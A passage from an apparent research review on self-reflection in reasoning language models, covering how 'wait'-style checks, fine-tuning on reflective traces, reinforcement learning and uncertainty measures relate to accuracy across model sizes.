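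QwQ-32B's result is harder to explain this way. On MATH-500 it started at 93.06%, close to the 14-billion-parameter model's 91.44%, so the two had similar room to improve. But QwQ-32B lost only 0.34 points, within chance variation, while the smaller model lost 2.22. Steering removed less of QwQ-32B's text, but even when mild suppression cut a similar share of the smaller model's tokens (23.5%, against 20.9% for QwQ-32B), the smaller model still lost 1.26 points.

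Banning reflective words did not clearly hurt QwQ-32B on the harder AIME benchmark either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, its scores changed by at most three answers out of 150, though the ban did not stop all checking. QwQ-32B therefore seems to depend less on visible reflection for reasons other than a ceiling on its scores. It is larger than the other models and is not distilled, and these experiments cannot separate the effects of those two differences.

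Results on professional accounting questions from MMLU also suggest that the ceiling only partly explains the difference between models. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 77.8% correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement, but strongly suppressing reflection raised its accuracy by 0.7 points. The Llama model started at 56.5% and lost 6.4 points under the same suppression.

The ranking of models can even reverse depending on how gains are measured. In Kang and colleagues' count of candidate answers, the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, gained about half as many points after its first answer as the two weakest, the distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. But it had far fewer wrong first answers, and later reflection reduced its errors by 14%, compared with 7 to 8% for the two weakest. The gain in points is more relevant to someone paying for tokens, while the percentage reduction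 in errors is more relevant to whether strong models are better at repairing their own mistakes.

The share of errors a model corrects is also an imperfect measure, because the mistakes that a strong model still makes tend to be the hardest to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest model, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7% of its errors when prompted, a smaller share than GPT-3.5 or the Claude model did. The paper calls this pattern a paradox, but each model was correcting a different set of errors, so the result doesn't show that the DeepSeek model was worse at correction. Its correction rate is also uncertain because it made only about six errors per 100 questions.

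### Self-correction by model size

Nyandwi and colleagues measured Behavioral Lift, the difference in accuracy between responses with and without a given behaviour, in models of different sizes. They tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text, on 300 MathVista questions.

| | 2 billion | 4 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift of self-correction, both versions together | +30.0 points | +14.2 | +5.9 |
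| Self-correction, reasoning version | 64.0% of responses | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Self-correction, other version | 4.7% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Expressed uncertainty, reasoning version | 66.7% | 77.7% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy, reasoning version | 72.0% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy, other version | 53.7% | 74.0% | 81.7% |

The measured lift from self-correction falls steeply as models get larger, partly because the calculation pools the two versions of each model. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning version produced about 93% of the responses with a self-correction and was 18.3 points more accurate than the other version. Those differences would create a pooled lift of about 12 points even if self-correction had no link to accuracy within either version. At 32 billion parameters, the two versions were almost equally accurate, so the same calculation gives a lift of about 1 point.

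Subtracting these amounts leaves a lift of roughly 18 points at 2 billion parameters, 16 at 4 billion and 5 at 32 billion. Pooling therefore explains a little under half of the fall. The rest could mean that larger models benefit less from correcting themselves, or that they had fewer serious errors to correct on the same 300 questions.

The frequencies fit the second reading fairly well. The largest reasoning model corrected itself about as often as the smallest but expressed uncertainty much less, which we would expect if it found the questions easier. Nyandwi and colleagues also interpret expressed uncertainty as a sign of difficulty. However, expressed uncertainty doesn't decline steadily with model size, since the 4-billion-parameter model expressed the most.

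Self-correction still has a lift in the strongest models when the questions are harder. The seven frontier models that Nyandwi and colleagues tested got about two-thirds of the GPQA-Diamond questions right, and self-correction had a lift of +14.1 points, more than twice the lift for the 32-billion-parameter model on MathVista. The +14.1 figure also pools models of different accuracy, so the two lifts are only loosely comparable.

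### Earlier answers but fewer decorative steps

Boppana and colleagues' probes suggest that large models might need less reflection on easy questions because their hidden states indicate the final answer earlier. Averaged over all positions in MMLU traces, the best probe predicted the model's final answer 55% of the time for the distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion, 73% at 32 billion, and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

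But the trend is uneven. The curves for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar, and many of the probes for the two larger ones failed, perhaps because training was unstable. Boppana and colleagues also left GPQA-Diamond out of the comparison because it was too difficult for the small models. The result therefore covers questions that mostly need recall, where a large model's knowledge gives it the greatest advantage.

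Results from the True Thinking Score, which measures how much the answer depends on a step, seem to suggest that stronger models do not gain less from reflection. Zhao and colleagues scored eight recent open-weight models on MATH problems and called a step decorative if its score was 0.005 or less. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative steps, with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The share did not fall steadily with size, since Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, had about 35%. The models also come from different families with different training, so size may not be the cause.

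A larger model can depend more on its written steps and still gain less from its checks. The duck problem shows how, using invented numbers. A large model reaches $18 in step 6 in 99 traces out of 100, so the recount can add at most one right answer. But if a researcher alters the earlier numbers and leaves the recount intact, the model may take $18 from the recount, which then gets a high score. A small model reaches $18 in step 6 in only 80 traces, and its recount corrects five of the other 20. But in most of its traces, changing the recount barely affects the answer, so the recount's average score is low.

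The two kinds of result also concern different text. The True Thinking Score covers every step, and most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. A large model could have fewer decorative steps because it relies on more of its calculations, even if it uses checks the same way a smaller model does.

### Questions that are equally hard for each model

A fairer way to compare stronger and weaker models is to give each one questions that are about equally hard for it. Lee, Kang and colleagues did this in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), using five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Gemma4 models. The questions were 93 recent competition problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, plus GPQA-Diamond without its answer options. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it solved in 25 to 75% of 16 attempts, so no model was near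 its ceiling or faced questions it could not solve.

They then found places where the models had spontaneously written one of nine expressions, such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively". At each of 13,400 such places, they generated eight continuations that kept the expression and eight that started just before it, with all nine expressions banned. The difference in success rate estimates the effect of reflecting there. For example, if five of eight continuations succeed with the expression and three of eight succeed with the expressions banned, the estimate is +25 percentage points. Each estimate is very noisy, but averaging over thousands of places makes the noise small.

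Small models wrote these expressions often, but their effect on success increased substantially with model size. The raw losses on GSM8K suggest the opposite. Larger models seem to benefit more from reflection than smaller ones when each model answers questions at the edge of its own ability.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to whether the model can already reach the right answer. Reflection helped mainly when the model was unsure and at least one of the eight sampled continuations had succeeded. When none had succeeded, reflection did little, and a prompt such as "Wait, let me double-check" brought only modest gains. A relevant hint written by a stronger model helped much more, and larger models generally made better use of such hints. Small models more often lacked something they could not get by rereading their own work. This distinction is only approximate, because a model with a 10%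 chance of success on each continuation would still fail all eight 43% of the time.

The experiment has two other limits. If the ban on the nine expressions lasted for the whole continuation, as the description suggests, the estimate includes the benefit of later reflections as well as the first, because the model could keep reflecting in the traces without the ban. Matching models by success rate also gives larger models harder questions, on which checking may help more.

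*Beyond Surface Alignment* provides some evidence for this second concern. When at least half of a model's sampled answers were already right, asking for a review often lowered accuracy on questions people rated as medium but usually still helped on hard ones. Part of the increase with size could therefore come from the questions.

Wolf and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing two distilled Qwen models on the same benchmark. When they restarted AIME 2025 traces, the results were similar for the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the larger model had more reflections that raised its chance of success. Most AIME questions are far too hard for the smaller model, so this fits the idea that reflection helps only when the answer is within the model's reach. It also means that stronger models can gain more from reflection on a hard benchmark and less on an easy one.

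There is less evidence from much larger models, but it is compatible with these results. Qwen 3.8 Max gained 8.4 points on Guo and colleagues' rebus puzzles, in traces where they could compare its first and final answers. That is more than twice the largest average gain Kang and colleagues found on mathematics in the older models they tested. The puzzles are very different from competition problems, but the result shows that a strong recent model can still gain substantially when the task is hard enough.

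### The strongest closed models

It is unknown how much the strongest closed models benefit from reflection. Their developers mostly keep the raw reasoning traces private, so outsiders cannot count candidate answers or see which checks changed them. Outsiders also lack the weights, so they cannot steer hidden states or train probes. The visible responses that Nyandwi and colleagues labelled may omit both failed attempts and routine checks.

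Extrapolating from open models could understate or overstate how much the strongest models gain from reflection. On GSM8K, larger models lose less under steering, which would suggest that the strongest models hardly need to reflect. The results on the matched questions suggest that the strongest models might benefit more than any model tested so far, but the largest model in that experiment had only 14 billion parameters. A developer could settle much of this by repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment on its own model, using problems that the model solves about half the time.

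## What does a model learn from reflective training examples?

Models trained on traces with more reflection become more accurate, mainly because their first answers improve. Their ability to correct an answer they have already written improves little. Most reflection in the training traces only confirms an answer, so it isn't obvious what the models learn from it.

### Traces cut at the first to the sixth answer

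Kang and colleagues studied the puzzle by varying how much reflection the training examples contained. They took a public set of mathematics problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and had Qwen3-8B write another trace for each problem. They then built training sets as follows:

1. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer and gave it as a candidate more than six times.
2. They made six versions of each trace, cut at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth.
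3. At each cut, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and had the original model write its final answer. They dropped the trace if that answer differed from the candidate at the cut, which happened less than 0.5% of the time.
4. They removed examples until each of the six sets contained 28 million tokens.

Cutting the duck trace at the first candidate answer would end it after step 6 and remove all five reflective steps. Later cuts leave longer traces, so the first set had room for 6,754 questions at about 4,100 tokens each, and the sixth for only 3,405 at about 8,200 each. If the questions in the two sets are similar, about half of the text in the sixth set comes after the first candidate answer.

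Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these sets and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how much better they did after training on the sixth set than on the first, averaged over the two models.

| Source of the traces | Total gain, points | From better first answers | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
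| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

First answers account for 93% of the gain with Qwen3-8B's traces but only 70% with DeepSeek-R1's, so the source of the traces affects how much the models learn to correct their answers. With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models used about as many tokens as before to reach a first answer, but then wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per question, for a benefit of 0.3 points.

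In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn to correct errors from examples of correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they found one Qwen3-8B trace that corrected a wrong candidate answer and one that only confirmed right ones. They built five training sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the problems had the corrective trace. The share of corrective traces had no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the models corrected a wrong candidate. Accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen. After a wrong candidate, the chance that the next one was right was 5.0 to 5.9% for Llama and 3.6 to 4.6% for Qwen.

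Traces with only confirmations were therefore as useful for training as traces with a correction. But the two groups may not have differed much, because a trace counted as corrective if it had at least one correction, even if it also had several confirmations.

### Why might first answers improve?

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces expose a model to several routes to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems. In the duck problem, a second route would be to subtract the $14 value of the seven eggs Janet uses from the $32 value of all 16, but the trace never does this.

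Their experiments do not test this hypothesis directly, but they give evidence against some alternatives. The sixth set covered half as many questions as the first, so broader coverage cannot explain its advantage. All six sets came from the same pool of traces, so the way the researchers selected problems probably does not explain it either. However, the results may not apply to problems that prompt less reflection.

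The length of the examples remains a possible explanation. The sets had the same total number of tokens, but each example in the sixth set was about twice as long, and long examples might teach a model to keep a derivation coherent. An experiment in *OpenThoughts* (2025) shows how hard it is to separate length from reflection. Removing reflection from 12,000 training traces lowered the trained model's average score by 49.1% in relative terms, but it also shortened the traces from 11,600 tokens to 300, which must have removed most of the ordinary reasoning as well. When the researchers instead dropped every trace longer than 2,048 tokens and left the others intact, the score still fell by 33.3%, though the model also had fewer examples to train on.

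Another possibility is that models learn a general way of working, and the content of the examples matters little. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained some models only on the right solutions and others only on the wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on right ones. On the training problems themselves, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, and 36.4% after training on right ones.

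In another test, the researchers trained two larger models only on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Their accuracy on new problems rose about as much as it did after training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems, so the models probably didn't improve by learning new facts or answers. But most of these experiments used solutions that Qwen3-4B wrote with its thinking mode off, which averaged 1,337 tokens. The results therefore show that the content of solutions can matter surprisingly little, but not that reflection is what helps.

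Other results fit the idea that several solutions to one problem are useful. With the total number of sampled solutions fixed, Yu, Liang and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from 500 problems with 128 solutions each as from 16,000 problems with four each. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result with just 50 training examples, where ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as 50 problems with one each. Extra solutions to the same problem thus helped about as much as new problems. However, neither experiment shows that the extra solutions used different methods, and both results would also be expected if models mainly learn a way of working.

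A direct test would have to distinguish new routes from restatements, and the measure in *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) could help. A language model summarizes the steps of two solutions, and the score depends on how much of the shorter solution's logic also appears in the longer one, so a more detailed version of the same solution gets a low score and a different strategy gets a high one. Researchers could use this measure to build two training sets of equal length, one with reflections that take new routes and one with reflections that repeat the old route. If training on the new routes produced better first answers, that would support Kang and colleagues' explanation.

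### Learning the turning points

The standard fine-tuning loss gives some reason to expect that a model learns more from new approaches than from restatements. The loss is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of an example, where p is the probability the model gives each token. When a trace repeats a calculation, the model can easily copy it from earlier in the trace, so p is high. A token with a p of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss and barely changes the model. A token that begins an unexpected approach might have a p of 0.05, which adds 3.0.

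Yu, Liang and colleagues tested what happens when training puts less weight on unexpected tokens. They compared the standard loss with a simpler one, −p. The gradients, which determine how training changes the model, are related by

∇(−ln p) = (1/p) ∇(−p).

The standard loss gives a token with a probability of 0.05 twenty times as much weight as the simpler loss. The simpler loss worked better on short solutions, but did much worse than the standard loss on traces that Qwen3-4B wrote in thinking mode. These traces averaged 9,062 tokens and often contained "wait" and "alternatively". Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also wrote more than 20,000 tokens per response after training with the simpler loss, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 with the standard loss.

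Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that models must learn the difficult transitions in long traces, including when to stop. This is plausible, but the change to the loss affected every unlikely token, including some in ordinary calculations.

### Reflection before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may partly strengthen a behavior the model already has. *From Emergence to Control* compared a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the distilled model DeepSeek made from the same family. On MATH-500, the pretrained model reflected in 0.6% of its responses, while the distilled model did so in nearly all of them.

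The researchers then gave the pretrained model the start of a distilled model's trace, cut just before a "wait", and let it continue. The pretrained model now reflected 18.6% of the time. They conclude that reflection is already latent after pretraining. They also report that the pretrained model's hidden states differ between reflective and other contexts.

The 18.6% might arise because the model recognized a point where a check was needed, or because it imitated the hesitant style of the inserted text, as models trained to continue text tend to do. Testing the model on traces cut where the distilled model did not reflect would help distinguish these explanations. If "wait" were almost as common after those traces, imitation would be the better explanation.

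*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests the ability more directly by giving a model reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, adding "Wait," and checking whether the model recovers. Models sometimes do so during pretraining, even when the wrong reasoning is their own. Because the researchers supply the "Wait," the results show that a pretrained model can recover from an error when given this cue, but not that it would stop to reconsider without it.

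OLMo-3 began writing "wait" often before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that its rate rose from 0.04 times per thousand tokens after its main pretraining to 4.03 during mid-training, a later stage with a different data mix that included reasoning traces.

Fine-tuning led two versions of OLMo-3 to correct themselves and express uncertainty at different rates. Nyandwi and colleagues compared the "Think" and "Instruct" versions on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, using copies saved before reinforcement learning. The Think version corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the Instruct version, and expressed uncertainty in 33.1%, compared with 1.0%.

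Reinforcement learning therefore cannot have created this gap. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3's rate of "wait" barely changed during fine-tuning on reasoning traces, going from 5.1 to 4.8 per thousand tokens. The Think version may mostly have kept a self-correction habit from mid-training that the Instruct version lost, rather than learned it from the traces. This is only an inference, because one study counted a word and the other used GPT-4o to label behaviour. Nyandwi and colleagues also caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

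### What a thousand examples teach

A model can learn the outward signs of reflection from few examples. In *Through the Valley* (2025), training small Qwen models on 8,000 long traces greatly increased the share of their MATH-500 responses that were reflective. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, reflective responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than others, regardless of the number of training traces.

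*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model also learns when to reflect by comparing two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. s1.1-32B learned from about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from about 800,000 examples. The researchers cut each trace at many points, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of the correct one. This probability often rose suddenly. They located the jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

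The jump divides the uses of "wait" into two kinds:

- A **rethink "wait"** comes before the jump, while the right answer is still unlikely. An example is "Wait, but in this case…".
- A **recall "wait"** comes after the jump, when the model would already give the right answer. An example is "Wait, but let me double-check…".

The "Wait" in step 7 of the duck trace would probably be a recall "wait", since the model has already reached $18. The labels depend only on position, so a rethink "wait" doesn't have to revise anything.

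The two models wrote similar numbers of recall "waits", but the model with less training data wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits". Each of its rethink "waits" was only about a quarter as likely as the other model's to be followed by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. The extra "waits" explain part of this difference. If both models had one such rise per trace, the extra "waits" alone would lower the share followed by a rise to about two-thirds of the other model's. The measured drop is much larger, which suggests that the model had learned to write "wait" but had not learned as well where it helps.

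Hwang and colleagues also banned words that were more common in wrong traces, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but". Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the model with more training data but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for the other. This fits the idea that the other model's use of these words was superficial. But that idea does not readily explain why banning words such as "therefore" and "so" raised its accuracy even more, to 74.9%. The jump analysis also shows only a correlation. A stronger model may have more sudden insights for other reasons, and "wait" may appear near them without causing them.

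### Changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also seems to improve first answers more than it improves later correction. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First-answer accuracy rose 7.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for a 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro followed reasoning shifts through training itself, which lasted 1,000 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 500 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shifts became neither more frequent nor reliably more helpful. For the smallest model at the highest temperature, traces with a shift were about as accurate as the others or less accurate throughout training.

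These models were small, and their accuracy on mathematics rose by only 4 to 8 points, so the results reveal little about whether shifts become more or less useful as models improve. The paper's regression for training stage also estimates one average effect of a shift across all checkpoints, so it can't show whether that effect changed during training. The evidence for that comes from comparing the raw accuracies at each checkpoint.

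Longer training can change how often a model reflects, but the direction depends on the method. In OLMo-3's published run, the model's use of "wait" peaked at 17.0 times per thousand tokens and ended at more than twice its starting rate. By step 400 of that run, the rate had risen to 1.58 times its starting value. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of the procedure, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value.

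Reinforcement learning can remove the word "Wait" from a model's responses. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in more than three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, but the word also nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the limit. In a parallel run that used "Next" as the opener, that word fell to 12% of its earlier rate. The training apparently removed phrases that did not help the model, but this doesn't show that it would also remove useful checks.

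The measured trend in reflection over training also depends on who or what labels the text. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and its final checkpoint. By the experts' labels, after weighting, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. With one language model as the judge, revisions appeared to fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it counted too many in the base model's text. With a second model as the judge, they rose from 1.5% to 12.9%. A judge that seems reliable on a finished model can therefore get the direction of change wrong, so researchers need to check its labels on both the base model and the final checkpoint.

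## Do models reflect more when they are uncertain?

Reasoning models reflect somewhat more when they are uncertain, but the link is weak, and its direction can change with the measure of uncertainty. Without reading a model's hidden states, researchers can judge its uncertainty from its failure rate on a question, the spread of its next-token probabilities, disagreement among its sampled answers, or its self-reported confidence. These measures can conflict. For example, a model may give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, or be certain of an answer but not of how to phrase the next sentence.

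### Harder questions

Yan and colleagues sorted GSM8K questions by how often DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered them correctly. Reflective steps made up 37.5% of all steps on hard questions, which the model got right less than half the time, and 25.8% on easy ones, which it got right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers steered the model away from reflection, both rates fell, but the model still reflected more on hard questions.

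Within each difficulty class, accuracy did not correlate with the reflection rate. If the model reflected more whenever an attempt was going wrong, the more reflective traces should have been less accurate, unless the extra checks repaired enough errors to hide the difference. The model therefore seems to respond more to the question than to how a particular attempt is going. This evidence is limited because the easy class contains few wrong answers.

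Kang and colleagues found the opposite, but they compared whole benchmarks and counted as reflection only what came after the first candidate answer. The table shows their figures averaged over eight models.

| Benchmark | Candidate answers per trace | Tokens before first candidate | Tokens after first candidate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easier) | 5.6 | 2,289 | 2,063 | 47% |
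| AIME 2024 | 3.7 | 9,701 | 2,782 | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.4 | 11,061 | 2,703 | 20% |

Models generally reflect more on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, than on the AIME sets when reflection is measured by the number of candidate answers or the share of tokens after the first candidate. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b gave slightly fewer candidates on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. In absolute terms, all eight models wrote more after their first candidate on both AIME sets than on MATH-500.

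The two studies can both be right because models do much of their checking on hard problems before they have an answer. Suppose an easy trace has 20 steps, with one check before the first answer and four after it. A hard trace has 100 steps, with 35 checks before the first answer and three after it. Reflection makes up 25% of the easy trace and 38% of the hard one, as in Yan and colleagues' data, yet the easy trace has more checks after its answer. The count over the whole trace is the better guide to whether models reflect more when they are uncertain, since a model is likely to be least sure while it is still looking for an answer.

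### Entropy just before a reflective step

A question's difficulty gives little information about when in a trace a model reflects. To study this timing, Yan and colleagues computed token entropy in traces from the same Llama model on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They paired each step with the next one and checked whether entropy was higher in steps just before a reflective step.

| Entropy of the earlier step | Next step reflective (16,582 pairs) | Next step not reflective (33,874 pairs) | Cohen's d |
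|---|---|---|---|
| Average over its tokens | 0.734 | 0.599 | 0.38 |
| Highest single token | 2.401 | 2.028 | 0.50 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a d of 0.38 means that a random step before reflection has higher entropy than a random other step about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the highest single-token entropy in each step, the figure is slightly higher, at about 64%.

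This percentage is called the AUROC, the chance that a measure scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.61, entropy is a poor predictor of reflection. About 33% of all steps in this analysis came before a reflective step. Among the third of steps with the highest average entropy, that share would be only about 42%.

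The comparison also pools steps from different questions, so hard questions could raise both entropy and reflection even if the two are unrelated within a trace. The reflection rates, 25.8% on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones, allow a rough estimate of this effect. If half the steps came from each group, hard questions would supply 59% of the steps before reflection and 46% of the others. To produce the observed entropy gap of 0.135 with no link between entropy and reflection within either group, average entropy would have to be about 1.0 higher on hard questions than on easy ones, which is nearly three times the spread across all steps. Difficulty therefore probably explains only part of the gap, although individual questions may differ more than these two averages suggest.

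A more serious problem is that token entropy also rises when the same idea could be worded in many ways. Reflective steps often come in runs, as in the duck trace, so many steps "before reflection" are themselves reflective and may have high entropy because they are conversational. A better test would compare only forward steps within the same trace.

### Entropy over a whole trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked a different question: are traces with higher average entropy more likely to contain a reasoning shift? They again compared attempts at the same problem, using the traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B. A rise of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a shift by 0.77, which would mean fewer shifts in uncertain traces. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.02 (p = 0.07), so the pooled data show no clear link.

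The pooled figure also hides large differences between tasks. The last two columns of the table come from the paper's shift rates at each temperature.

| Task | Odds ratio for entropy | Shift rate, three lower temperatures | Shift rate, highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 2.05 | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Rush Hour puzzles | 1.19 | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.58 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

In mathematics, 2.65% of traces contain a shift. An odds ratio of 0.58 would lower that rate to about 1.6% in traces with entropy one standard deviation above average. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest, without testing it, that high entropy in mathematics often comes from aimless exploration, while real changes of strategy occur in more orderly traces.

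Temperature might also explain some of the pattern. The regression pools all four temperatures without controlling for temperature, and a higher temperature probably raises entropy by leading the model into less predictable text. At the highest temperature, shifts became more common in crosswords and less common in mathematics, which matches the direction of both odds ratios. The directions don't match in Rush Hour, and the crossword result is doubtful because the paper reports conflicting shift counts for that task.

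Measuring entropy just before a step and averaging it over a whole trace can lead to opposite conclusions about whether models change strategy when they are uncertain. Suppose trace A has ten steps of equal length. Nine have an entropy of 0.3, and one, just before the model changes strategy, has an entropy of 1.5, so the average is 0.42. Trace B has an entropy of 0.8 throughout and never changes strategy. The change in trace A follows a spike in uncertainty, but trace A still has a lower average entropy than trace B.

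Reflection can also lower the average entropy directly. When a model repeats a calculation, most of the tokens are easy to predict, so a long confirmatory check adds many low-entropy tokens. The two studies also count different events, since most of the steps that Yan and colleagues flag are checks rather than changes of strategy.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested whether shifts are more useful when entropy is high. In mathematics, traces with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than others in the top fifth by entropy, and 22.9 points less accurate in the rest. Some of this contrast arises because high-entropy traces are less accurate to begin with, so they have less accuracy to lose. After controls for the problem, entropy and training stage, a shift went with about a third of the usual odds of a right answer in the low-entropy group. In the high-entropy group the estimate was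 about three-quarters, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no difference. Shifts therefore look less like a bad sign when entropy is high, but there is no evidence that they help.

### Unsure of the wording or of the answer?

Semantic entropy is a more direct measure of doubt about the answer than token entropy. A researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

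SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the share of samples in group c. If nine of ten samples for the duck problem give $18 and one gives $16, the semantic entropy is about 0.33. If all ten give $18, it is zero, however open the model's choice of the next connecting word is.

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) measured semantic entropy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 questions ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. When the model gave ten short answers per question with no written reasoning, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88, so disagreement between its answers was a good sign of error.

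Semantic entropy could also show whether models reflect when they are unsure of the answer. Researchers could stop a trace before each step, make the model answer several times, and measure how much the answers disagree. If reflective steps tended to come where disagreement within a trace was greatest, that would be much stronger evidence than a rise in token entropy, because having several ways to word the next step can raise token entropy but could not produce this pattern.

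### "Wait" in right and wrong traces

If reflection signals doubt, wrong traces should contain more of it. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability a model gives to each word directly after a blank line, where a new step begins, and averaged it over each trace. Unlike a word count, this measure doesn't depend on which word the model happens to sample. They used 30 questions from AIME 2024 and 100 each from GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

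| Model | Word | Right traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| s1.1-32B | "Wait" | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| s1.1-32B | "Alternatively" | 10.3% | 18.4% |
| QwQ-32B | "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |

"Therefore" showed the opposite pattern in all three models. For QwQ-32B, "wait" was not among the five words most strongly linked to wrong answers, so how strongly "wait" indicates a wrong answer depends on the model.

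The comparison between wrong and correct traces doesn't hold the question fixed. Wrong traces probably come disproportionately from AIME and GPQA-Diamond, and models may write "wait" more often on those benchmarks whether or not they answer correctly. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, for a reasoning model, the link between expressed doubt and wrong answers almost disappeared when they compared attempts at the same question.

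Hwang and colleagues did run one test comparing such attempts. They sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 question, discarded the 20% in which words linked to wrong answers were most probable relative to words linked to right ones, and combined the remaining answers. Across the 30 questions, this added two correct answers for QwQ-32B, one for s1.1-32B and none for the distilled model, compared with a simple majority vote. The words may help to identify bad attempts, but these gains are too small to show that they do, and AIME 2024 was also among the benchmarks used to choose the words.

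The same gap between the two groups of words correlated strongly with the confidence that models stated when asked, reaching 0.99 for the distilled model. However, the models chose from ten confidence classes, and the reported rank correlations and significance levels are what five or six data points per model would give. The researchers therefore seem to have correlated class averages instead of individual traces, which hides most of the variation. When they measured confidence by the probability of the tokens in each trace, the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. Even these may be inflated, because both quantities come from the same next-token probabilities.

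### Weighing hedges against checks

Counting "wait" treats every check as a sign of trouble, although a check might also resolve a doubt. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to separate the two with the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = hedges / (checks + 1).

Hedges are expressions such as "maybe" or "not sure", and checks are ones such as "let me check" or "substitute back". A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 6/(2 + 1) = 2, and three more checks would lower it to 1. The researchers started with words that several language models associated with doubt or checking, then added phrases with similar meanings from 90 traces by each tested model.

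The full score combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence V:

score = z(−HVR) + z(V),

where z subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that both parts are on the same scale. A higher score means less uncertainty.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH. Four were open-weight models with full reasoning traces, and three were closed models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) that show only summaries. The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 21 model-benchmark pairs.

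| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.790 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

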